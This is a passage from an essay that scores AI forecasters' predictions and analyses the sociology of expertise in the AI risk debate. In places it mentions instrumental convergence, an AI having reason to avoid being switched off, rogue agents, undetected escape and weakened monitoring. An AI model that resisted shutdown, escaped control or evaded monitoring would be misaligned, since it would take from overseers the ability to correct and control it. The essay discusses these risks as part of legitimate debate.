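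Alexander gives the simpler answer that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that if the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He adds that abilities are correlated in people, rats and other animals, and that AI models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better forecasts.

Pinker's argument is a sound warning against careless extrapolation. The same model can lead in mathematics and trail in software engineering, and his 2023 remark that AI would exceed people at some things and not at others still describes today's systems. But the core warning about AI risk does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. A system that was better than people at hacking, persuasion, business and biology would be just as dangerous if psychologists classed those as four separate abilities. Pinker's claim that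 AI will "probably always" be worse than people at some things is a forecast about capabilities, and his past forecasts are a reason to trust it less.

His argument about experiments has held up much better. He wrote that even a very clever mind can't deduce how the world works by thought alone, because somebody has to run the clinical trials and build the particle accelerators. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, eight for trials and two for thinking. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the two years of thinking to about 18 hours, but the drug would still take just over eight years, so the project would be only 1.25 times as fast.

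This limits some routes to catastrophe more than others. An AI that had to invent a new weapon might need laboratories and time, and people could notice. But ten years of pure mathematics would shrink to less than four days, and breaking into computers is closer to mathematics than to drug trials. AI research falls in between, since its experiments run on computers but the large ones still take months. How much these experiments would slow the process Christiano describes depends on facts about AI research that Pinker's argument doesn't cover.

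His third argument is that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of doom. In a chapter for the 2019 book *Possible Minds*, Pinker complained that people play out disasters in a "probability-free zone". People now give probabilities, and he objects to those too. He cites Alexander's estimates of between one in five and one in three, and calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire of the exchange, awards him a point for that phrase.

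This objection doesn't depend on how good AI is, so Pinker's mistakes about ChatGPT don't weaken it. There are no past superintelligences to calculate a frequency from, and Christiano himself says his figures are subjective. But the objection applies equally to low estimates. Anyone who calls the scenarios "preposterous" is also estimating their probability, with no better data. A number is at least clearer than a word like "serious", which could mean 1% or 40%.

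Pinker has had more trouble with the idea that AI might seek power. In 2022 he mocked people for imagining that an intelligent tool would "develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers who discussed the exchange in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* were surprised that he could argue about AI for years without seeming to know of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek power as a means to almost any goal, without any lust for it. Here the charge of ignorance fits a sceptic fairly well, at least as he wrote then. His essay that opened the exchange contained a better reply, which was that an intelligent system has to balance several goals against each other. A machine with several goals is less likely than the paper-clip machine to sacrifice everything to one of them. But it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, so this weakens the case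 for instrumental convergence without refuting it.

### Yann LeCun and the object on the table

Pinker thought ChatGPT failed the question about Mabel because no text had ever spelled out that people live for continuous stretches of time. LeCun had made a stronger claim of the same kind in January 2022, in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model that learns only from text, even a "GPT-5000", would never know it.

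About a year later, in March 2023, researchers at Microsoft published tests of an early version of GPT-4 that had learned from text alone. They asked it to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three so that the laptop could rest on them. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces another of their tests, in which someone moves Alice's file to a different folder without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that she would look in the original folder.

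The researchers invented situations that did not exist on the web, such as the one with the eggs, so that the model could not have read the answer. The same precaution matters for LeCun's example, because once he had described the table on a popular podcast, a model that got that exact question right might only have read the transcript.

LeCun can still say that the models lack a proper understanding of the physical world, and the limits of robots are some evidence for this. In slides from March 2024, he pointed out that a ten-year-old learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, and that no robot could (LeCun, 2024). But in 2022 he had wrongly predicted what the models would fail to learn, not just how they would learn it.

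The same slides contain a broader claim, that autoregressive language models "can not approach human-level intelligence". An autoregressive model writes one small piece of text at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. LeCun had argued much the same that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The claim can't be scored because it has no date and no agreed test, although the theorems that such models have since proved make it harder to believe. In the slides, LeCun also agreed with those who warn about AI risk that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains". He had no doubt about this, but added that "We should welcome that not fear it".

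In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun (2026) recalls that he had spent at least ten years trying to get machines to learn how the world works by predicting what happens next in a video. He acknowledges that he was surprised when a simple form of the same idea worked so well on text.

### Gary Marcus and the bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus wrote the question about the trophies and many others that GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander put the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He tried a similar question with each one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. He bet that larger models would stop making these mistakes, and later models did.

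In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Marcus says that this was never the point, and that his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up the training data would not by itself solve hallucinations and reasoning. That may be true, but nobody can check it, because AI companies changed the training as well as scaling up, most obviously when they built reasoning models. A claim about what scaling alone cannot do is also of little use for predicting what AI will be able to do next year.

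Aaronson noticed in 2022 that Marcus and Alexander had both offered concrete bets about 2030, and that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric did.

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
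- do the same with a new novel
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
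- turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The bet made sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus needed only a chance above about 9%, so he could sensibly accept the bet even if he expected to lose.

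Brundage needs AI to do at least one of the three prize-winning tasks, because all the others add up to only seven. Those three are also the hardest to judge. The two men left the decision to a panel that both must accept, and gave it months to decide if necessary.

Marcus also made a shorter-term forecast. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his claim that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count he was right, since in September 2026 he put the number solved at "approximately zero" (Marcus 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). That count now looks too low. In November a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, and the proof-checking program Lean certified the proof. The last task on the list is to produce proofs of that kind, though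 passing requires success on 20 papers out of 20. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month, and the judges may have to decide whether mathematics counts as a scientific discovery. The bet has a year left and nobody has won it.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

People who warn about AI risk have made bad predictions too. In November 2016, well before he began giving such warnings, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

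AI Forecast Ledger lists Hinton's prediction under "Radiologists obsolete" and scores it as a miss. That is harsher than his words, but fair about the five years. The ten years ended last month. AI now helps to read many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly because he had been thinking only of reading images. His main mistake was this narrow view of the job. He knew as much as anyone about neural networks, but much less about what radiologists do, which includes talking to patients and advising other doctors.

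Another of Hinton's forecasts has come to look better with time. In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, a 2019 article in The Gradient, Marcus complained that AI researchers exaggerated. One of his examples was a 2015 interview with *The Guardian* in which Hinton suggested that a new approach would help machines master natural conversation. The newspaper reported that he expected computers to have common sense within a decade. This looked like hype in 2019, but by 2025 chatbots could hold a conversation on almost anything and answer Pinker's question about Mabel.

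### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

Yudkowsky's early record is poor. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive no later than 2010. In blog posts from 2008 he mocked people who had high hopes for neural networks because the networks resembled the human brain, and asked why nobody compared them to an earthworm's brain. Four years later neural networks began to take over AI. In March 2023 he told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to become, so he had underestimated it, as LeCun and Pinker had.

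Yudkowsky did better in a dispute with Christiano over how AI would improve. Both think AI is dangerous, but Christiano expected fairly steady progress and Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In February 2022 Christiano wrote down their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025, under the same time limits as the students. His own was below 8%, and Yudkowsky's was above 16%.

In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right about AI progress would then have reason to favour Yudkowsky by two to one, but not by much more, because he had also thought the medal unlikely. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem under the same conditions at less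 than 4%, and both systems failed to solve it, as he had expected.

Christiano also wrote down in advance how an early medal would change his estimates. It would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few people on either side have made this kind of commitment, which makes it much harder to explain away a surprise afterwards.

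### Daniel Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. His team says he correctly predicted models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on the export of AI chips. The philosopher Dan Williams has forecasters like Kokotajlo in mind when he argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) that sceptics should take the idea of imminent superintelligence seriously, because some of its proponents have impressive forecasting records.

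Supporters can pick examples as selectively as critics do, so this section also includes predictions that Kokotajlo got wrong. In his story, AI matches expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in November 2022. He also expected the internet to split into separate ideological territories, each with its own censorship, which has happened much less than he predicted. Still, the story is remarkably good for a forecast written in 2021.

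"AI 2027", which his team published in April 2025, is bolder. In its scenario, AI overtakes human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. Most of it can't be scored yet, but some of its claims about 2026 can already be compared with events.

The *AI 2027* scenario gave its imaginary leading company, OpenBrain, revenue of $45 billion for 2026. In the spring, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave this prediction a 70% chance of being right. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to a filing that *Fortune* reported in November. The growth rates in the same report imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months, so Anthropic should pass $45 billion for the year even if its quarterly revenue stops growing.

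The stock market was predicted to rise by 30% during 2026. After the autumn sell-off, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares was only about 4% above its level at the start of the year. Traders on the prediction market Manifold also gave only a 28% chance that companies had released a model trained with 10^27 arithmetic operations by the end of 2025.

The most important prediction for 2026 was that AI would make the leading company's research on algorithms 50% faster. If this prediction is wrong, the rest of the story happens later or not at all. METR tried to measure the speed-up at Anthropic in October but found the evidence hard to interpret, so the prediction has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

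Williams separates the direction AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. Musk's predictions show why this distinction is useful. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates a version of this prediction as mostly false, and Marcus points out that Musk has since made nearly the same prediction for the end of 2027. Musk has repeatedly been right that AI would improve a great deal but wrong about the date.

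### The records side by side

| Who | Claim | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Neural networks deserve no special hope for resembling brains | 2008 | Neural networks took over the field; he gave no date |
| Hinton | Computers will have common sense within a decade | 2015 | Roughly right |
| Hinton | Deep learning will do better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | 2016 | Wrong at five; AI has not replaced them after ten |
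| Kokotajlo | Year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 | 2021 | Largely right; too slow on Diplomacy |
| LeCun | Text-trained models will never learn simple physical facts | January 2022 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky | More than 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | February 2022 | It happened |
| Christiano | Less than 8% chance of the same | February 2022 | It happened |
| Pinker | Doubts that each larger GPT will avoid the last one's blunders | June 2022 | Wrong on the examples discussed |
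| Alexander | Size will fix those blunders | June 2022 | Right on the examples discussed |
| Pinker | AI will improve, but not exponentially | February 2023 | It improved, exponentially by some measures |
| LeCun | Autoregressive language models cannot approach human-level intelligence | March 2024 | Disputed; he gave no date |
| Musk | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Wrong |
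| Brundage, against Marcus | AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Open |
| Marcus | No system will solve more than four of those tasks by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Right by his own count |
| "AI 2027" | Leading AI company earns $45 billion in 2026 | April 2025 | Very likely right |
| "AI 2027" | Stock market rises 30% in 2026 | April 2025 | Very likely wrong |

The risk sceptics in the table mostly erred by expecting too little of AI, while the warners sometimes expected too little and sometimes too much. The sample is small and uneven, with some people's best-known mistakes next to other people's favourite successes, so counting the rows wouldn't reliably show which group predicted better.

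### People who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has featured many of the leading AI researchers, used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026, he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

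Patel had spoken to the experts for years, so he was hardly uninformed. He changed his view because the systems changed, and someone who had stopped following AI in the spring would have missed the reason. It is less clear whether that reason is good enough. A computer can check a proof, which lets an AI make thousands of attempts and learn at once which worked. Most work is messier and harder to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. AI research involves both kinds, since a training run produces a score but deciding which experiment to run does not. In the month of Patel's announcement, Epoch gave the best models research tasks from its own work. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings.

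Other people have become less worried. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. A month earlier, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under control. The article disagrees with them and argues that some of the largest problems are still ahead.

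Patel changed his mind about when very capable AI will arrive, and Dalrymple about what it will do to us. Someone could accept both revised views and expect superintelligence soon without much fear of it. Christiano became more worried between September and November 2026, after the summer's rogue agents and the autumn's mathematics. He and Dalrymple both work on AI safety and know current systems far better than most people who argue about them, but Dalrymple became less worried that year.

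## Why the dispute turns on who counts as an expert

As the cases of Dalrymple and Christiano show, knowledge of current AI systems doesn't by itself decide what people think about the risk. People still argue about who has that knowledge, partly because those who count as experts get to advise governments, direct research money and speak on the news. Sociologists and philosophers studied disputes over who counts as an expert long before the public debate about AI.

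### Who is a real AI researcher

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked instead how scientists make this distinction in practice and what they gain by it. He called their efforts boundary-work.

One of his cases is the dispute over phrenology in Edinburgh in the early 1800s. Phrenologists believed the brain has a separate organ for each trait, such as benevolence or wit, and that they could read a person's character from bumps on the skull. William Hamilton, a philosopher, challenged the leading phrenologist, George Combe, to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on the theory. Combe replied that the experts could not judge it fairly because most had already expressed contempt for it, and he told his audiences to examine nature for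 themselves. Edinburgh University denied him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section for phrenology.

Like Hamilton, Etzioni challenged a theory by asking whether the people who did the real work believed it, in his case by surveying AAAI fellows. Yampolskiy's answer, that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts" on danger, is close to Combe's. The big difference is that Hinton and Bengio sided with the people warning about AI risk in 2023, while no leading anatomist had sided with Combe.

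Calling someone a "doomer" serves some of the same purposes as calling someone a "pseudo-scientist" did in Edinburgh. The label classifies people by their conclusion, so it can apply to Hinton as easily as to someone who has never trained a model. Whether someone is a "real AI researcher" is a more respectable test, and Brooks and Ford both applied it when they dismissed prominent warners for not working in AI.

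People who warn about AI also draw boundaries around their field. For years "AI safety" mostly meant preventing a catastrophe. Then people who worked on biased or unreliable software began to use the term too, and some of those warning of catastrophe switched to "alignment", whose meaning also broadened. Yudkowsky suggested "AI notkilleveryoneism", which never caught on. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay that Luke Thorburn of King's College London co-wrote, points out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a discriminatory system is not a safety matter for the people it harms. If a government wants a safety expert on a panel, it matters a good deal whether that means somebody who studies rogue agents or somebody who studies faulty hiring software.

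Even people who study these disputes question others' expertise. Tech Brew quotes the UCL survey team as complaining that a few powerful people drown out everyone else, and that some of those few are "self-proclaimed 'experts'".

According to Gieryn's theory, people describe science differently depending on whom they want to keep out. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall did this while campaigning for public support for science. When he argued against the clergy, he described science as useful and based on observable facts, and he backed a proposal to have the nation pray for one hospital and see whether fewer of its patients died. Engineers were a different kind of rival, because their steam engines and telegraphs had impressed the public and owed little to scientists. Against them, he said that science was about the theory behind the facts and needed no practical use to justify it.

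Tyndall gave both descriptions himself. Complaints about people who warn of AI risk seem to have changed in a similar way between 2017 and 2026, but different people made the earlier and later complaints. Confirming the prediction for AI would require evidence that the same people changed their criteria for expertise when the list of people giving warnings changed.

Gieryn also found scientists drawing boundaries to avoid blame. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences opposed government limits on publishing research that might help the Soviet military. It argued that universities did basic research, which had contributed very little to Soviet weapons. When it discussed funding, though, the panel argued that America's technological lead rested on basic research. If AI researchers followed this pattern, they would blame users for the harm AI does, and nearly a quarter of the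 answers in the UCL survey did concern bad or careless use. However, two-thirds of the researchers surveyed agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do. This result does not fit the pattern, and it surprised O'Donovan and colleagues.

The theory's main weakness is that it fits almost any argument about competence. Someone who rightly objects to a dentist flying an airliner is also doing boundary-work. Gieryn himself did not think the scientists he studied were acting in bad faith. He wrote that science really is both practical and theoretical, and that Tyndall emphasised whichever side helped him.

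### Doubt among makers, users and opponents

In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book on the guidance of nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that people who relied on the missiles without making them had the fewest doubts about their accuracy. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how those figures had come about, and had more doubts. So did people who opposed the missile programme or favoured a rival weapon. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), a later chapter, gives a short account of this pattern, in which committed users sit at the bottom of a trough on a graph of doubt against distance from the technology.

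Applied to AI, the theory gives these predictions:

| Position | In the missile case | In AI | Predicted doubt that the technology works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Guidance specialists | People who train and test models | High |
| Committed users and promoters | Officers and officials who relied on missiles | Investors, executives and keen customers | Low |
| Opponents | Supporters of bombers, such as Senator Barry Goldwater | Critics of the AI industry | High |

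Some evidence fits this theory. In the UCL survey, 7% of company researchers named hype as their main worry about AI, against 4% of other researchers, and company researchers are more likely to be makers. Some critics of the industry have dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect", the sort of doubt the theory predicts from opponents. But the theory also predicts that machine-learning experts would be more doubtful than economists, and in METR's trial the two groups were equally overoptimistic.

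People who warn about AI risk fit the graph worst. Goldwater opposed reliance on missiles and thought they would miss, whereas Yudkowsky opposes the development of superintelligence and thinks it would work too well. The graph covers one kind of doubt, about whether the machine will perform as its promoters say. The dispute over AI involves at least two, because a person can be sure that AI will become very capable and still doubt that anyone will be able to control it.

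The trough fits views about control somewhat better. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and unpublished evidence made METR's reviewers trust the company's monitoring less. Both cases fit the idea that people close to the work have more doubts. LeCun is the obvious exception, since he has built AI systems for decades and has no such doubts.

The theory has also met objections unrelated to AI. According to a blog post about a reading group's discussion, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), the graph's horizontal axis mixes up how close people are to the making of the knowledge with politics, such as which branch of the military they serve in or whether they are running for president, as Goldwater was in 1964. Marc Andreessen's confidence in AI could likewise come from his distance from the laboratory or from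 his firm's investments, and the graph doesn't separate the two.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the idea on climate science in 2005 by interviewing and observing people who build computer models of the climate. Many groups contribute to such a model, so she found it hard to separate makers from users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting shortcomings in their own models. Both problems are at least as serious for AI. The engineers who build the next Claude use the present one to do it, and Epoch's staff, who had built none of the leading models, found faults in them by giving them work from their own jobs.

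### Certainty that grows with distance

Harry Collins, the sociologist who passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, had described a simpler pattern in the 1980s, borrowing the poet Thomas Campbell's line "distance lends enchantment". In the 1970s, physicists were arguing over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Those who had built detectors knew how delicate the equipment was and disagreed about whose worked. People who read about the result in a textbook or newspaper saw none of this, so the result looked much more certain to them. In Collins's account, certainty keeps growing with distance, whereas in MacKenzie's it falls again among opponents.

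Chivers's headline, for example, presented a carefully hedged statement by Christiano, which never mentioned Coxon, as support for Coxon. The same happens to findings that sceptics like. METR's trial became widely known for the slowdown it measured, though METR considered this the less robust of its lessons.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the idea for AI as a whole, and that "there is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". Their evidence does not establish this. They found that researchers had many different worries, but people can have different worries and each be sure of their own. Testing the idea would require measuring how certain people are at different distances from the technology. The survey comes close to this with a question about which data companies should be allowed to use to train AI. Only 5% of researchers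 answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public, so the people further away were less certain. But that question was about policy rather than facts, so it is also a weak test.

### Whose field AI risk is

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), defines trespassers as experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then championed large doses of vitamin C as medicine. Researchers tested the treatment, found that it didn't have the effects he claimed, and dismissed him. According to Ballantyne's account, as quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

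Ballantyne advises people to doubt that trespassers judge reliably and to be more modest themselves. But Pauling trespassed on medicine, which had specialists who knew how to test a drug and could settle the matter with trials. AI risk has no equivalent group of specialists. Whether training gives a system the right goals is a question for machine learning, whether anyone would notice an escape is one for computer security, and whether humanity could survive an attack is one for people who study war and disease. Nobody is an expert on all of these, so anyone who either gives a P(doom) or calls the danger preposterous is trespassing somewhere.

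Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, describe experts' trespassing on other fields as a common problem wherever several fields share a question, such as what makes people rational. Collins and Evans raised a related problem in 2002, when they argued that sociologists had shown that decisions about technology should involve more people than the certified experts, but that nobody had worked out how many more. Counting everyone as an expert on AI risk would give a chemist's opinion the same weight as Bengio's, while counting only people who train models would leave Marcus's question about how a machine would win a war unanswered.

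The theory predicts that experts judge worse outside their own field, and forecasts provide a rough check. Hinton's prediction about radiologists fits the theory, but superforecasters' results fit less well. Superforecasters regularly make predictions outside their own fields, and in the 2022 tournament they matched the specialists over the full set of questions, though they did worse on AI.

Neil Levy and R. Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that people with relevant skills and evidence can justify trespassing, or judging questions outside their own field, more often than philosophers have thought. But they must also know whom to defer to, which means taking specialists' opinions, and the shape of their debates, very seriously. Good superforecasters do this routinely. Steven Pinker did not in 2022, when he dismissed the idea of power-seeking AI without addressing instrumental convergence,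 the argument that gaining power would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Someone who warns about AI makes the same mistake if they describe how it would kill everyone without consulting anybody who studies pandemics or war.

Deferring to specialists is harder when they disagree. Ballantyne and Dunning mention research in which people with a good working knowledge of the scientific method trusted scientists' conclusions more than others did. On AI, such people would still have to choose between Hinton and LeCun.

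### Two communities and their complaints

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the information scientist Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the institutions of people who warn about AI risk. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future have merged into one community with shared moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities, which support one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. A student might find arguments about AI risk on a forum, get advice on a career in AI safety, win a prize for an essay, and then do research that cites the community's forecasts.

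If they are right, members should agree with one another more than the evidence alone would lead them to, and should overestimate how widely others share their views. The 2022 tournament supports the second prediction, because the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. But machine learning also has its conferences, prizes and hiring networks, so people who fear extinction are not the only ones with a community of this sort. Its members also disagree about some things. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, have argued for years about how suddenly AI will improve.

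The people Ahmed and colleagues studied have a rival community, which studies the harms AI does now, such as discrimination and the treatment of workers. The two communities quarrelled in public after the Pause letter of March 2023. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes this as the start of a conflict over identity, in which people pick a side and adopt its opinions. Thorburn and colleagues call the sides Ethics and Alignment, and stress that both are caricatures. Feelings were so high that they withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name anyone who had commented on the draft.

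The Ethics side complained that people worried about extinction belittled its work, took most of the money and attention, and seldom explained how AI would kill anyone, which it considered sloppy science. Some people on the Ethics side had lost jobs for raising concerns about AI, often at companies that now spend heavily on alignment. The Alignment side complained that it got insults such as "fetish" and "pseudo-religious" instead of arguments. Some critics traced its concerns to racism or eugenics and used a single acronym, TESCREAL, for seven movements that people on the Alignment side considered distinct. One person quoted in the essay described a taboo, saying that anyone who raised the danger would "be mocked and treated like a crazy person" and might find it harder to get a job.

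Some of the hostility came from a difference in manners. People from the Alignment side went to Ethics conferences and asked researchers directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue agents. Such directness is normal in Alignment circles, but the researchers felt interrogated.

The two sides also disagree about a fact, which Thorburn and the other authors consider the main difference between them. The Alignment side thinks people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while the Ethics side thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Most of their other disagreements, such as which research deserves money, follow from this one. Nobody has shown that better evidence about rogue agents would leave the dispute unchanged, as it would if identity were the whole explanation.

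In an identity conflict, people's worries should also fall into two groups. The UCL survey partly supports this, since researchers who think AGI is inevitable worried more about existential risk and less about hype. But they also worried more about privacy (5% against 2%), which is one of the Ethics side's concerns. Most of the researchers surveyed named a worry that fits neither caricature, such as criminals using AI.

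Some of the people described reject the idea of a schism. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of both the AI industry and the extinction warnings, published a 2023 essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism is a split within one group, but the two communities grew out of different disciplines.

### Doubt as a political tool

Scholars have given less attention to risk sceptics than to warners. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and so is hardly neutral, asked in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) whether AI companies might one day promote doubt about superintelligence to protect their profits. Tobacco companies had funded efforts to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and fossil fuel companies had done the same with climate change. He thought most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was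 honest intellectual debate, but that it could easily become political.

Johnston's findings about accounts with industry ties suggest that some of this had happened by 2026. But the comparison with tobacco fails in one respect, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk, while no cigarette company's chief executive campaigned to warn people that the company's product might kill everyone.

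A sceptic can also apply Baum's argument to people who warn about extinction. Thorburn and the other authors list ways in which such warnings benefit companies, such as making their products sound powerful to investors and their jobs sound important to recruits. The warnings also attract readers for the media, and people tend to think pessimists are clever and optimists naive. Either position can therefore serve somebody's interests, and LeCun could reasonably ask why his view needs a political explanation when he has given technical reasons for it.

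### How jobs sort people by opinion

People's opinions about AI affect which jobs they choose, so safety researchers could be more worried than the people who build products even if neither job changed anyone's mind.

Suppose 1,000 students take the same course and leave it knowing exactly the same things about AI. When they graduate, 200 of them are worried about extinction and 800 are not. Half of the worried ones take jobs in safety, compared with one in twenty of the others. Everyone else builds products:

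| | Safety jobs | Product jobs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Not worried | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Share who are worried | 71% | 12% | 20% |

Someone who warns about AI risk could say that the graduates who study the danger professionally take it seriously, and a sceptic could say that those who build AI aren't worried. Both statements are true, but neither is evidence about the danger, because all 1,000 graduates know the same things and formed their opinions before they started work.

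After a few years their knowledge will differ as well. The safety researchers will have read about instrumental convergence, and the product builders will have learnt to make models faster and cheaper. A survey would then find, as Field's did, that people familiar with the risk literature worry more, although in this example the worry came first. Resignations would widen the gap in worry. If a quarter of the worried product builders left their jobs for reasons like Coxon's, the share of worried people among those remaining would fall from 12% to 9%.

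The percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. To measure them, researchers would have to ask people about AI risk before they take their first job and again some years later. Coxon's impression was that his colleagues at Anthropic had grasped the stakes and those at OpenAI had not. This would fit with worried people preferring Anthropic, but also with people becoming worried by working there. Selection can't fully explain people's views, since Dalrymple became less worried while working on AI safety.

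### Explaining a belief and testing it

Gieryn's anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect, and phrenology threatened both. They were also right that bumps on the skull don't reveal character. Combe compared himself to Galileo, whom the authorities had rejected too, but he was wrong about phrenology. Knowing why each side drew the boundary of science where it did would not have helped anyone in 1820 find out whether the bumps revealed character. That required measuring skulls, which Hamilton did. Combe believed that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women, but Hamilton found that it was larger in women.

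Likewise, whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether everyone who warns about it picked up the fear of extinction on a web forum, or whether every risk sceptic owns shares in an AI company.

Where a belief came from matters to someone who is counting how many experts hold it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and then ten researchers warn of one. Each would be 1.5 times as likely to give a warning if the danger were real as if it were not. If the ten reached their views independently, the listener multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, which raises them from 1 to 9 to about 58 to 9, a probability of roughly 86%. If nine of them took their view from the tenth, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability rises to 14%.

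Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Ahmed and colleagues' description of the AI safety community is a reason to treat its members' opinions as only partly independent. Academic machine learning researchers share a professional habit of avoiding speculation, so the 80 AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's survey did not give 80 independent opinions either.
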